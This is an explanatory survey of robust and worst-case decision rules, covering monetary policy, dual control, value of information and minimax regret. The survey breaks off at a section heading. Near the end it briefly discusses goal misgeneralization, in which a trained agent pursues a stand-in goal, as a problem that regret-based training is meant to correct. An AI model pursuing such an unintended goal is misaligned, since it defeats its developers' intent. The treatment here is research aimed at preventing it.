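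This model simplifies one of the earliest findings on robust monetary policy. *Policy Rules for Open Economies* (1999), by Laurence Ball, worked out the best interest-rate policy for a small trading country, assuming that shocks in different periods are unrelated. In a comment on the paper, Thomas Sargent let the central bank distrust that assumption. He fixed the total size of the shocks but let an imaginary opponent choose how they were related over time. As the bank's concern for robustness grew, the two coefficients in its rule rose from 1.04 and 0.82 to 1.17 and 1.13, and then to 1.55 and 2.08. Barlevy warns that Sargent's exercise differs from this model because Sargent's bank also worried about shocks that don't average zero.

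### Uncertain trade-offs between targets

A bank with two targets can act more strongly on one by acting less strongly on the other. Giannoni (2002), in *Does Model Uncertainty Justify Caution?*, studied a bank that is unsure of the trade-off between its goals. In Barlevy's simplified version, the bank dislikes both inflation π and the output gap *y*, which is how far output is from its normal level. Its loss is α*y*² + π², and the two are linked by

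$$\pi = \lambda y + x$$

After a shock *x* raises inflation, the bank must let output fall by 1/λ to lower inflation by one point. The bank chooses a level of inflation without knowing λ. Unless it lets inflation absorb the whole shock, the worst case is always the lowest possible λ, because lowering inflation then requires the largest fall in output. The bank therefore acts as if λ had that value, and does not need to balance two opposite risks.

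For example, let α and the shock both be 1. If the bank knows λ is 1, it lets inflation rise by 0.5 and output fall by 0.5. If λ could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, it lets inflation rise by 0.8, and output then falls by 0.2 if λ turns out to be 1. Economists call this stabilising output more aggressively, but the bank is also doing less about inflation. Letting inflation absorb the shock is the one choice whose result doesn't depend on λ, so the bank moves toward it, much as Brainard's bank moves toward doing nothing.

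In Giannoni's full model, a robust policy makes the interest rate more responsive. The bank dislikes swings in inflation, output and the interest rate, so it normally offsets only part of a shock. It doesn't know how strongly spending reacts to interest rates or how strongly inflation reacts to output. In the worst case, both reactions are as strong as the data allow. Stronger reactions make policy more powerful but also make outside shocks more damaging, and the second effect is larger at the estimated values. With the response to output held at 0.5, the robust response to inflation is 8.3, compared with 2.2 for a bank that trusts its estimates.

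The benefit is modest. The worst-case loss falls from 3.30 to 3.02, but the loss when the original estimates are right rises from 2.28 to 2.46, a change of about 8% in each case. Giannoni still considers a strong response cautious, writing that in this model "caution induces the policymaker to be more responsive".

### Robust rules in estimated models

Onatski and Stock (2002), in *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model*, tested robust rules in a model estimated from American data. The rules set the interest rate at one multiple of inflation plus another multiple of the output gap. The best multiples depended on which errors the central bank wanted to guard against.

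| Errors the bank guards against | Response to inflation | Response to output gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.71 | 1.58 |
| Any mix of model errors and bad shocks, with squared losses | 6.42 | 2.75 |
| Any mix of model errors and bad shocks, judged by the largest deviation | 4.80 | 3.33 |
| Model errors that change over time, in every relationship | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Model errors that change over time, only in how inflation and output affect each other | 3.0 | 1.73 |

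The response to inflation was weaker still when the model errors were constant over time. It fell below 2.71, toward 1, the level below which the model economy becomes unstable. Onatski and Stock also proved that robustness does not always require stronger action. In a simpler model where the bank is uncertain only about how output affects inflation, the ordinary optimal rules already tolerate as much error as any rule can.

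Onatski and Stock's explanation for the strong rules combines both kinds of uncertainty. In the bank's worst case, the economy is unstable when left alone and policy has almost no effect on it. A strong response causes large swings if the original model is right, but it limits the damage in the worst case. When they added measurement errors, the first robust rule in the table became only slightly weaker, apparently because the errors hardly changed which model was the worst case.

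In *Robust Monetary Policy with Misspecified Models*, Tetlow and von zur Muehlen asked whether worst-case reasoning could explain why the Federal Reserve seemed to respond less than economists' optimal rules called for. They measured how far each rule would eventually raise the interest rate if inflation stayed one percentage point higher. The Federal Reserve's estimated rule would raise it by 2.6 points. The optimal rule for a bank that cared mostly about inflation and trusted its model would raise it by 16.7 points. If that bank guarded against errors of no particular form, the increase would be 23.1 or 21.4 points, depending on how it measured losses.

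More specific doubts had the opposite effect. For a bank that cared mostly about output, the ordinary rule's figure was 6.6. Rules that guarded against errors in particular coefficients or time lags had figures between 1.1 and 3.2, close to the Federal Reserve's. Tetlow and von zur Muehlen conclude that policy tends to become stronger as the bank's doubts become vaguer.

Some of the difference in strength may come from the rules' different goals. The rules for vague doubts were designed to keep the worst-case loss low, while those for specific doubts were designed to keep the economy stable under the largest possible errors, however high the loss. The weaker rules could also perform poorly when the original model was right. In that case, one that guarded against a permanent change in any of the model's coefficients produced a loss of 17.3, compared with 3.8 for the ordinary rule. In a later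 study of American inflation in the 1970s, Tetlow and von zur Muehlen (2003) found that robust rules helped only when the designers tailored them carefully to the problem.

### How much of this is due to pessimism

Barlevy attributes the strong responses to the models rather than the worst-case rule, because a Bayesian, who assigns probabilities and minimises expected loss, would also respond more strongly when persistence is uncertain. Even if the Bayesian's probabilities are symmetric around the midpoint of the range, the best response is stronger than the one for the midpoint itself, because more persistent shocks cause greater losses under either rule.

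One can check this with the earlier examples by having the Bayesian assign equal probability to every value in each range. The shock is 1 in the first four rows, and the bank's best estimate of the effect is also 1. In the last row, the best estimate of persistence is 0.6.

| Uncertain quantity and range | No uncertainty | Bayesian | Worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of policy, 0.5 to 2.5 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
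| Effect of policy, 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Effect of policy, 0.5 to 1.1 | 1 | 1.19 | 1.25 |
| Effect of policy, −0.5 to 2.5 | 1 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Persistence of shocks, 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

The figures support Barlevy. Both banks do less than the confident bank in the first row and more in the third and fifth. The worst-case rule strengthens the response a little in those two rows, but most of the increase comes from the shape of the problem. The two banks behave very differently only when the sign is unknown, and in that case the worst-case rule is much more cautious.

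The worst-case rule makes a difference when the extremes are unlikely. Suppose the Bayesian is 98% sure that persistence is 0.6 and gives 1% each to 0.3 and 0.9. The Bayesian's best response is about 0.61, while the response under the worst-case rule is still 0.71. If an analyst decides that persistence could be as high as 0.99, the worst-case response rises to 0.90, even if nobody thinks that value is likely.

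### When a stronger action is an unfamiliar one

The size of the shock, as well as the strength of the rule, determines whether the instrument moves beyond the range in the agent's data. With a response of 1.25 per unit of shock, a shock of 0.4 calls for a move of 0.5, which the bank may have made many times. With the damped response of 0.67, a shock of 5 calls for a move of more than 3, which it may never have made.

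Comparing rules by their coefficients can also exaggerate how much behavior changes. In Giannoni's model, the robust rule's coefficient on inflation is nearly four times the ordinary one. But because the robust rule keeps inflation steadier, the typical movement in the interest rate is only about 19% larger if the original estimates are right. The rules that Tetlow and von zur Muehlen derived for vague doubts are a clearer case of unfamiliar action, since their long-run response to inflation is about eight or nine times the Federal Reserve's 2.6. But the response was already 16.7 for a bank that trusted its model, so worst-case reasoning explains only part of the difference.

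None of these models treats a large move as less well understood than a small one. In the equation for *y*, the tenth unit of response has the same effect as the first, so evidence from small moves applies fully to large ones. If that assumption fails, a rule that is robust to the listed errors may perform badly under others.

A designer can include this doubt in the uncertainty set. In the invented bank example, policy has an effect between 0.5 and 1.1 per unit. If the bank has never responded by more than 1 and thinks each unit beyond that could have an effect anywhere from 0.5 to 5, its robust response to a shock of 1 falls from 1.25 to 1.07. The added doubt removes most of the move beyond its past responses but not all of it, because if the bank stopped at 1, its worst case would still be that it had done too little.

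## Probing: when guarding against the worst case requires an experiment

A central bank may not know whether raising its interest rate will push inflation up or down. If it can act only once, doing nothing gives the best worst-case outcome. But if it acts every month, it could learn the direction of the effect from a small change now and use that knowledge in later months. Guarding against the worst case over many steps can therefore require an agent to try an input whose effect it doesn't know.

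Engineers call this problem dual control, which A. A. Feldbaum introduced in 1960. *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (2026) describes how a single input both incurs a loss now and determines how much the next measurement reveals about the unknown quantity. The input that is best for limiting the immediate loss may be poor for learning, and vice versa.

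### A system with an unknown sign

In an invented example, an agent wants to keep a number *x* near zero, but *x* doubles at every step. The agent can push it with an input *u*, without knowing which way the push will go:

$$x_{t+1} = 2x_t + b\,u_t + w_t, \qquad b = +1 \text{ or } -1, \qquad |w_t| \le 0.5$$

The sign *b* never changes, *w* is an unpredictable disturbance, and the agent sees *x* exactly. The uncertainty set contains both signs, each combined with every possible sequence of disturbances.

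Suppose *x* starts at 1. The worst case for the next step is 2 + |*u*| + 0.5, so zero input is best, as it was for the bank. An agent that looks one step ahead therefore applies no input. It then learns nothing about *b*, so it applies no input at any later step either.

Now suppose the agent tries an input of 0.6. The next *x* will be between 2.1 and 3.1 if *b* is +1, and between 0.9 and 1.9 if *b* is −1. These ranges don't overlap, so the agent learns the sign of *b* as soon as it sees the next *x*. It can then cancel everything except the latest disturbance, which keeps *x* within 0.5 of zero from the second step on. With an input of 0.5 or less, a disturbance could hide the sign.

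| Largest possible distance from zero | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 2.5 | 5.5 | 11.5 | 23.5 |
| Probe with 0.6 at once, then correct | 3.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wait one step, probe with 0.6, then correct | 2.5 | 6.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The probe doesn't have to be a good guess at the right correction. An agent that assumed *b* = +1 and applied the full correction of −2 would also learn the sign, but it might end up at 4.5. To minimize the largest distance it ever reaches, the agent should probe immediately, with an input just large enough to reveal the sign. A fixed rule such as *u* = −*kx* can't replace learning the sign, because it multiplies *x* by 2 − *k* under one sign and by 2 + *k* under the other, and one of these is always at least 2.

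### Rantzer's games against an adversary

The control theorist Anders Rantzer has worked out general versions of this problem. Rantzer (2020), in *Minimax Adaptive Control for a Finite Set of Linear Systems*, treats it as a game over the system

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t$$

where *A* describes how the state changes by itself and *B* how the input acts on it. The controller chooses each input using the record so far. The adversary chooses *A* and *B* once, from a known set, and a disturbance at every step. Leaving out the weights, the controller tries to minimize, and the adversary to maximize,

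$$\sum_t \left(|x_t|^2 + |u_t|^2 - \gamma^2 |w_t|^2\right)$$

The last term penalizes the adversary for its disturbances. If the controller can keep the sum at or below zero when the system starts at the target, the total squared error and effort never exceed γ² times the total squared disturbance. A smaller γ therefore gives a stronger guarantee.

The 2020 controller has a finite list of models. At each step it finds the model whose predictions best fit the data so far and applies the feedback rule designed for that model. Rantzer tried it on a double integrator, roughly an object that the controller can push but whose position is all it can measure, without telling the controller which direction a push would move the object. No linear feedback rule can stabilize such a system for both directions. In simulations, the controller was more active at the start than one that knew the direction,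 and this activity gave it the information it needed. When Rantzer reversed the direction at step 10, the controller took longer to adapt because the old data still favored the old direction.

The worst disturbance in this game grows exponentially. It keeps the current state so large compared with the past data that the controller can never determine the sign with confidence. The guarantee still holds because the game penalizes the adversary for every disturbance.

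Rantzer (2025), in *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems*, solves one version exactly. There, *A* multiplies the length of the state by a known factor α but may turn it in any direction, *B* has an unknown sign, and inputs cost nothing. The smallest γ that any controller can guarantee is

$$\gamma_* = \alpha + \sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$$

When α is 2, as in the scalar example, this is about 4.24. A controller could achieve 1 if it already knew the system, so the rest is due to having to learn it.

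The solution also includes a test for whether the controller has learned enough. The controller scores how strongly the record supports the best-fitting model and compares the score with 2α²|*x*|². If the score is at least that high, the controller treats the model as true, which engineers call certainty equivalence. Otherwise it randomizes. In one dimension with α at 2, it can do so by choosing between inputs of 2*x* and −2*x*. With no evidence it picks each with equal probability, and with half the required evidence it picks the better-supported input three times in four. The threshold rises with the square of the state, so a controller with enough evidence near its target may not have enough after a large disturbance.

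### Why the 2026 controller randomizes

*Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) allows much more uncertainty about *B*, whose strength and direction can both vary within a set made of two mirror-image halves. The controller knows *A*, partly to keep the formulas simple and partly because Rantzer considers *B* the central difficulty, since a controller can't learn about *B* without using the input.

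At each step, the controller looks for a saddle point, which is an input and a model such that neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that one exists here if the cost is linear in each player's choice. The cost contains *u*², so it isn't linear in a single definite input, but a controller that randomizes can choose the averages of *u* and *u*² separately, and the cost is linear in those. *Minimax Optimal Adaptive Control for Systems on Cones* (Rantzer, 2025) remarks that this randomization activates the input when the data are insufficient.

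The adversary's side of the saddle point determines whether the controller explores. For the calculation, the adversary may blend models from the two halves of the set. When the data are informative enough, the worst case is a single model from the set, and the controller applies the best input for that model, with no randomness. When the worst case is a blend of the two halves, the controller still doesn't know which way its input pushes. It sets its average input so that neither half is worse than the other (randomizing is a hedge here as well as an experiment), and adds enough random variation to satisfy

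$$\mathbb{E}\,u^2 \;\ge\; \frac{|Ax|^2 - (1-\gamma^{-2})\,|x|^2_{I-S}}{\beta + (1-\gamma^{-2})R}$$

Here *S* and *R* weight the state and the input in the cost, $|x|^2_{I-S}$ is |*x*|² minus the weighted cost of the state, and β limits the strength of *B*. If the state would shrink fast enough on its own, the right-hand side is negative and the controller may do nothing.

This explains Rantzer's simulation, in which the state has two components. Without control, one halves at every step and the other grows by 10%. With the settings Rantzer chose, the formula requires the controller to act only when the state would otherwise shrink by less than about 6% in one step. The state starts almost entirely in the shrinking component. The controller stays inactive for three steps because exploration isn't yet worthwhile, so it learns nothing about *B*. At the fourth step it randomizes its input once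 and quickly learns how the system responds. Someone who watched only the first three steps might conclude that this controller never experiments, even though it follows the same rule throughout.

### What makes an experiment worthwhile

Probing helps guard against the worst case only if doing nothing would lead to a bad outcome, as it does when the system is unstable without intervention. Suppose *x* halved at every step in the scalar example instead of doubling. An agent starting at 1 could do nothing and never get further from zero, while a probe of 0.6 might take it to 1.6.

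Instability isn't strictly necessary, because a steady loss can also justify an experiment if it lasts long enough. Jia (2026), in *Sharp Critical Minimax Laws and No-Learning Thresholds in Continuous-Time Adaptive Control*, studies an agent whose ideal action is −*h*, where *h* is unknown but lies between −*H* and *H*. Taking no action reveals nothing about *h* and loses up to *H*²/2 per unit of time. Over a period *T*, inaction has the best worst case exactly when

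$$H^4\,T \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

For a period of 1, the agent should experiment only if *H* is above 0.84, but this threshold falls to 0.42 for a period of 16. The gain from experimenting is tiny just above the threshold and grows roughly with the fourth power of the distance past it.

The agent must also be able to learn something that remains true long enough to use. *Minimax dual control with finite-dimensional information state* (Kjellqvist, 2024) describes a system in which the controller keeps losing this knowledge. The controller can measure its distance from the target but not which side it is on, like someone aligning an antenna by signal strength. The better it controls the system, the less sure it becomes of the side, and if it reaches the target exactly, it loses that information altogether. Kjellqvist's controller always moves by 0.7 of the measured distance, and repeatedly learns,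 forgets and relearns the direction. A controller that minimizes only the current cost fails to stabilize this system.

An agent may not need to experiment deliberately even when it must learn. *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (Ho, 2026) reverses the scalar example, so the agent knows what its input does but not how the state moves by itself.

$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + u_t + w_t, \qquad |a| \le \Delta, \qquad |w_t| \le 1$$

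Ho judges a controller by the largest distance from zero it reaches, starting from zero. The lowest worst case any controller can guarantee is 1 + Δ, and the controller that achieves it never probes. It tracks which values of *a* fit the record and acts as if the middle one were true. Starting with a probe of size η raises the worst case to 1 + (1 + η)Δ. If Δ is 5, a probe of size 0.6 raises the worst case from 6 to 9.

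The probe is wasteful because the agent would get the information anyway. Whenever a disturbance moves the state away from zero, the agent learns something about *a* from how the state moves next. If *a* could change at every step, these observations would be useless, and for Δ of 1 or more no controller could guarantee any limit.

Ho restricts the result to this criterion and notes that controllers judged by total squared cost, like Rantzer's, can do best by probing. But probing can also help when controllers are judged by the largest distance. In the scalar example, an agent starting at zero stays within 1.1 of zero if it probes with 0.6 immediately, compared with 2.1 if it waits one step. The agent learns nothing by waiting because only its own inputs can reveal *b*.

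### Experiments that cannot be undone

All of these agents can recover from a bad experiment. Suppose instead that the system in the scalar example is permanently destroyed if *x* goes above 3 or below −3. If *x* is 1 and the agent probes with 0.6, *x* might reach 3.1. But if the agent does nothing, *x* will pass 3 within three steps, whatever the disturbances. Destruction is the worst case either way, so if the agent considers it equally bad whenever it happens, maximin gives no reason to prefer waiting.

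An agent at 0.5 can still stay safe by probing immediately. It can't get further than 2.1 from zero, and after that it can control the system. If it waits one step, it might be at 1.5, and a probe from there could take it to 4.1. The irreversible limit is therefore a reason to experiment earlier, while a bad result would still leave the agent within the limit.

The result changes if the experiment itself can destroy the system. Suppose that when *b* is −1, any input larger than 0.5 destroys the system immediately. The worst case of probing is then destruction, wherever the agent starts. If the default is stable, maximin rules out the probe, no matter how unlikely it is that *b* is −1 or how useful the information would be. If the default also leads to destruction, maximin is again indifferent between the two, and only a safer alternative, such as Cohen and Hutter's mentor, would give the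 agent a reason not to experiment.

According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026), designing exploration that guarantees stability, safety and efficient learning at the same time remains an open problem.

### When a maximin agent declines free information

So far, information has been worth having if the agent didn't have to give up too much to get it. Under maximin, though, an agent may do worse with information even if it gives up nothing to get it. In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern (2014) describe a doctor who learns a patient's address before deciding whether the patient has flu or tuberculosis. Tuberculosis may be more common in some neighborhoods, but the doctor has no idea which.

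Suppose the doctor knows that one third of such patients have tuberculosis, and loses 1 for a wrong diagnosis and nothing for a right one. Each scenario is a possible relationship between address and disease, and the doctor judges a diagnosis by its expected loss in the worst scenario. Without the address, the doctor diagnoses flu and expects to lose 1/3. Once the doctor knows the address, the probability of tuberculosis could be anything from 0 to 1, because perhaps everyone with the disease lives in that neighborhood, or nobody does. The range widens this way whichever address the doctor sees, an effect statisticians call dilation. Tossing a coin between the two diagnoses now gives the lowest worst-case expected loss, which is 1/2. A doctor who foresaw this would decline to look, and would even accept an extra loss of up to 1/6 to avoid learning the address.

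As Grünwald and Halpern point out, this can't happen to an agent that starts with a single probability distribution and updates it by conditioning. I. J. Good proved that such an agent, judging by its own probabilities, should always use all the information it has. The maximin doctor, however, is inconsistent over time. The doctor's best plan before looking at the address is to diagnose flu whatever the address is, but after looking, the doctor recalculates and abandons that plan. Looking would do no harm if the doctor kept to the plan. The controller in Rantzer's 2020 game also recalculates at every step, using the current state and the record, but the resulting policy is optimal for the whole game.

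Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, avoids the inconsistency by having the agent choose in advance how it will respond to each possible signal. Its options then include ignoring the signal, so information can't make its guarantee worse. It can even be worth more to a maximin agent than to any agent with definite probabilities. In Iskandar's example, each of two actions pays 1 in one state of the world and −1 in the other, and the agent knows nothing about the probabilities. Without information it can guarantee only −1, and with perfect information it gets 1, so the information is worth 2. For an agent with definite probabilities, it would be worth at most 1. (If the maximin agent could toss a coin between the actions, it could guarantee an average of 0, and the information would be worth 1 to it as well.)

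*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) proves that, for a class of problems, more informative experiments are also more valuable to agents that apply the worst-case rule only after seeing the data. The doctor runs into difficulty because the observation widens the range of possible probabilities whatever its result. In the scalar example, a probe of 0.6 instead narrows the possibilities, since every result leaves only one possible sign.

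## Minimax regret: when missed gains count as losses

The maximin agents described so far experiment when their default could end badly. An agent using minimax regret also has reason to try an unfamiliar action that might turn out much better than the default, because it counts a missed gain the same way as a loss.

### How much to give an innovation

Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, works this out for a planner who divides a population between a status quo treatment and an innovation. From long experience, the planner knows that the status quo is worth *s* per person. The innovation is worth *b*, which could be anything from *L* to *U*, and *s* lies between those bounds. If a share δ of the population gets the innovation, the average value is

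$$(1-\delta)\,s + \delta\, b$$

Under maximin, the planner assumes that *b* equals *L*. Since *L* is below *s*, every person who moves to the innovation lowers the average, so the best share is zero, however high *U* is.

Under minimax regret, the planner has two possible mistakes to weigh. If the innovation is worth *U*, everyone should have had it, and the planner loses *U* − *s* on each person left with the status quo. If it is worth *L*, nobody should have had it, and the planner loses *s* − *L* on each person who did. A larger share reduces the first loss and increases the second, so the larger of the two is as small as possible when they are equal:

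$$(1-\delta)(U-s) = \delta(s-L) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \delta = \frac{U-s}{U-L}$$

With *s* at 0.6 and the innovation worth between 0 and 1, the share is 0.4.

| Share given the innovation | Average value if it is worth 0 | Average value if it is worth 1 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (maximin) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 (minimax regret) | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |

The innovation can get a larger share just because the planner knows less about it. Suppose its range is centred on 0.5, which is worse than the status quo. If the range runs from 0.3 to 0.7, the share is 0.25. The share rises to 0.4 for a range of 0 to 1, and to 0.49 for a range of −4.5 to 5.5. This effect depends on being able to divide the population, because a planner who had to choose one treatment for everyone would compare midpoints and keep the status quo in all three cases.

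The share also depends heavily on the most optimistic scenario. If *U* rises from 1 to 3 while *L* stays at 0, the share doubles to 0.8, however unlikely the planner thinks the new scenario is. Maximin has the same weakness with the most pessimistic scenario.

In Manski's problem the planner knows exactly what the status quo is worth. Guggenberger and Huang (2024), in *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play*, prove a similar result for a planner who has only a sample of one treatment's successes and failures and no data on the other. One minimax-regret rule gives the untested treatment a share equal to the tested one's observed failure rate. If the tested drug cured 70 patients out of 100, the untested drug goes to 30% of future patients. This is Manski's formula with the observed success rate in place of *s*. The largest regret is 1/4 whatever the sample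 size, because more data on the tested drug provide no information about the untested one.

### When the data make no difference

Savage complained that maximin can make testing pointless. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove a general version of this for a policymaker who sees noisy data before choosing between a new policy and the status quo. Keeping the status quo, whatever the data, is a maximin rule if the status quo's lowest value across all scenarios occurs in one where the new policy is no better.

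The proof starts with the scenarios where the status quo is at least as good as any alternative. No rule can beat the status quo in those scenarios, so no rule's worst case can be better than the status quo's worst value there. By the condition, this is also the status quo's worst value overall, which the policymaker can guarantee by ignoring the data and keeping the status quo.

The condition always holds if the policymaker knows the value of the status quo and the new policy might be no better. It fails in the earlier example where the familiar option's supplier might go bankrupt, because the familiar option is at its worst in a scenario where the unfamiliar one is better. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that if both options could be arbitrarily bad, then typically every rule is a maximin rule, so the criterion gives no guidance.

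Their main example concerns a government deciding whether to adopt a policy that other countries have tried. It assumes that the policy's effect at home differs from the effect in the most similar country by no more than a fixed amount. Under maximin, the government never adopts the policy, however good the foreign results look. The data are noisy enough that any result could occur in any scenario, so a government that adopts after excellent results will sometimes adopt a harmful policy. If the policy is harmful, adopting after excellent results does worse on average than never adopting.

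Under minimax regret, the government's decision depends on the data. In an example calibrated to an earlier empirical study, the policy's effect at home could be up to 18.75 higher or lower than in the most similar country. Under one minimax-regret rule, the government adopts the policy nowhere if that country's estimate is below about −18.75 and everywhere if it is above about 18.75. Between those values, the share covered rises steadily with the estimate, following Manski's formula with the status quo worth zero.

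Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that when the data leave enough doubt about the effect, infinitely many rules minimize the largest regret. If the estimate is 19, the rule just described covers everyone, while another minimax-regret rule covers about 91% of the population. Specifying only "minimax regret" therefore doesn't fully determine what the agent will do.

Minimax regret can also lead an agent to ignore data, depending on its objective. In *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples*, Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov (2023) consider a planner who cares about a chosen quantile of the outcomes, such as the median, instead of the average. Outcomes lie between 0 and 1, and the planner knows this quantile for the existing treatment. If it is above 1/2, the only minimax-regret rule is never to use the new treatment. If it is below 1/2, always using the new treatment is a minimax-regret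 rule, so the planner could abandon the familiar treatment even if every patient in the trial did badly on the new one.

### Choosing a treatment with no successes

Guggenberger and Huang found a stranger case by computer. Exact minimax-regret rules are hard to derive, so they used an approximation algorithm in which the planner and Nature repeatedly respond to the average of each other's past moves. In one run, the planner has 5 results for treatment 1 and 10 for treatment 2. If treatment 1 succeeds in 1 of its 5 trials and treatment 2 fails in all 10, the computed rule always chooses treatment 2. Guggenberger and Huang call this "quite counterintuitive" and don't explain it.

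The choice of treatment 2 is better explained by the planner's initial assumption that its success rate is at most 10% lower than treatment 1's and at most 20% higher. Lack of data on treatment 2 can't be the reason, because it has twice as many results as treatment 1. If treatment 1 works for 10% of patients, the assumption puts treatment 2's success rate between 9% and 12%. Ten failures in a row on treatment 2 are about 1.4 times as likely at 9% as at 12%, but the possible gain from choosing it is twice the possible loss. So if the planner gives those two rates equal weight before seeing the data, treatment 2 still has the higher expected success rate.

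The results for equal samples fit this explanation. With five patients on each treatment and no successes for either, the rule always picks treatment 2. When each treatment has one success, it picks treatment 2 about 95% of the time, and when all ten patients recover, it does so about 53% of the time.

However, the explanation doesn't account for all of the rule's choices. With the samples of 5 and 10, if treatment 2 has one success instead of none, the rule almost always picks treatment 1, even though a success for treatment 2 should not count against it. The likely reason is that the criterion barely constrains the choice here. So few successes suggest that both treatments rarely work, so the difference between them is small. By direct calculation, the choice in this case changes the planner's expected regret by less than 0.002 in any scenario, while the rule's largest regret is roughly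 0.03. Minimax regret limits only the largest regret, so a rule can behave oddly where the choice matters little and still be close to optimal.

### Optimism and pessimism with a fixed dataset

An offline agent must often choose one action outright from a dataset it cannot add to. Pessimistic agents do this by comparing lower confidence bounds. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, ask whether regret justifies that choice. They score each action by

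$$\hat r(a) + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n(a)}}$$

where $\hat r(a)$ is its average reward in the data and *n(a)* the number of tries. A negative α makes the agent pessimistic, zero makes it neutral, and a positive α makes it optimistic, so that it favors actions with little data.

In the earlier example, the familiar action, with 1,000 tries, had a pessimistic score of 0.56, and the unfamiliar one, with 4 tries, had a score of 0.14. Adding each action's adjustment instead of subtracting it changes the scores to 0.64 and 1.36, so the agent picks the unfamiliar action.

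Xiao and colleagues prove that, within a suitable range of α, all these agents have the same worst-case regret up to a logarithmic factor. Any algorithm's worst-case regret is at least a constant divided by the square root of the number of times the least-tried action was tried. These agents exceed that bound by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of actions and tries. The least-tried action could be much better than its observed average, in which case a pessimist loses by avoiding it, or much worse, in which case an optimist loses a similar amount by choosing it.

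The agents differ on particular problems:

- A pessimistic agent does well when the data contain many tries of at least one good action.
- An optimistic agent does well when there is a good action and the data contain many tries of every action worse than it. The agent can then rule out the bad actions, and it gives the rarely tried ones the benefit of the doubt.
- For a neutral agent, Xiao and colleagues can guarantee a good result only when the data cover both a good action and every action worse than it.

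Simulations with 100 actions gave consistent results. The pessimist performed best when the data mostly repeated the best or the tenth-best action, and the optimist performed best when the data rarely included the best action or any of the ten best.

Pessimism has an advantage when there are many actions, because its condition is easier to meet. Suppose the data heavily cover five of ten actions, chosen at random, and barely cover the other five. The pessimist then has a better guarantee than the optimist with a probability of at least 99.6%. With two actions, one of them heavily covered, this figure falls to 50%. Coverage in real data is seldom random. Records of a competent operator should favor pessimism more strongly, while records of mostly failures should favor optimism.

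For any algorithm, Xiao and colleagues construct a problem on which some other algorithm with good worst-case regret does better by an arbitrarily large factor. They then propose a criterion that does favor pessimism. It divides the regret on each problem by how hard it would be to estimate the best action's value if one already knew which action was best. By this measure, the pessimistic agent is within a logarithmic factor of optimal, while the optimistic and neutral agents can do worse by an arbitrarily large factor.

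This criterion is reasonable if the data probably describe a good action well. But it penalizes an agent only lightly for missing a good action that the data barely cover, while minimax regret counts the full loss. The argument for pessimism therefore depends partly on a prior decision to treat some missed gains as less serious than others.

### When a rejected option changes the choice

Regret compares each option with the best one available, so adding an option can change the agent's choice even if the agent would never pick the new option. In this invented example, the agent must choose one option outright, and the familiar option is worth 6 in either scenario.

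| | Value in scenario 1 | Value in scenario 2 | Largest regret without the gamble | Largest regret with the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar option | 6 | 6 | 4 | 14 |
| Unfamiliar option | 0 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Gamble | −10 | 20 | – | 16 |

Without the gamble, the agent picks the familiar option. Adding the gamble raises the best value in scenario 2 from 10 to 20, so the regret of both original options rises by 10 there. The familiar option now has a higher maximum regret than the unfamiliar one, so the agent switches, even though it never picks the gamble and has learned nothing new about the other two options. A maximin agent would pick the familiar option in both cases.

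Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is strictly the best in at least one scenario, adding a suitable extra option can make it the minimax-regret choice. The extra option must be extremely good in that scenario and bad in all the others. Planners who use minimax regret to choose between competing firms' projects are therefore open to manipulation. In one of their examples, a planner can approve any combination of three projects, X, Y and Z. The planner approves X and Y if Z is not on offer, but only Y if Z is on offer, even though the planner rejects Z.

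Repairing the rule is difficult. Anderson and Zachary show that with at least three options, any continuous rule that looks only at regrets and is immune to this effect amounts to minimizing expected cost under some set of probabilities. The planner would again have to assign the probabilities that minimax regret was supposed to avoid. Comparing each option with the median option instead of the best one makes this manipulation harder, because adding one extreme option moves the median much less than it moves the best.

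An AI agent that generates its own plans may be especially exposed, because the more speculative plans it considers, the more likely it is that one of them offers an enormous gain in some scenario. Filtering out such plans after the agent has ranked its options will not solve the problem, because they will already have changed how the other options rank.

### Choosing training environments by regret

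Developers can also use regret to decide where an agent should train. In a method called unsupervised environment design, a program generates training environments, such as mazes, and looks for those the agent handles worst. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis and colleagues (2020) look for mazes where the agent does much worse than a second agent. A program that looked for the lowest reward could produce mazes with no exit. Neither agent can solve such a maze, so its regret is zero and a search for high regret would not favor it.

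Minimax regret may help with goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a stand-in goal that matched the intended one during training. Suppose the two goals conflict in 1% of environments, and the agent loses 1 unit of reward by following the stand-in there. Its average loss is only 0.01, so training on randomly drawn environments does little to correct it. Its largest regret is 1, so a program that searches for high-regret environments will keep producing ones where the goals conflict. Abdel Sadek and colleagues (2025) prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that approximately maximizing average reward can leave the wrong goal in place, while approximately minimizing the largest expected regret cannot. In their grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on random environments, but did not always find the minimax-regret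 policy.

The unfamiliar situations in this case are simulated, so a bad result does little harm. A planner who tries an innovation on real people could seriously harm them.

### When a trial can do lasting harm

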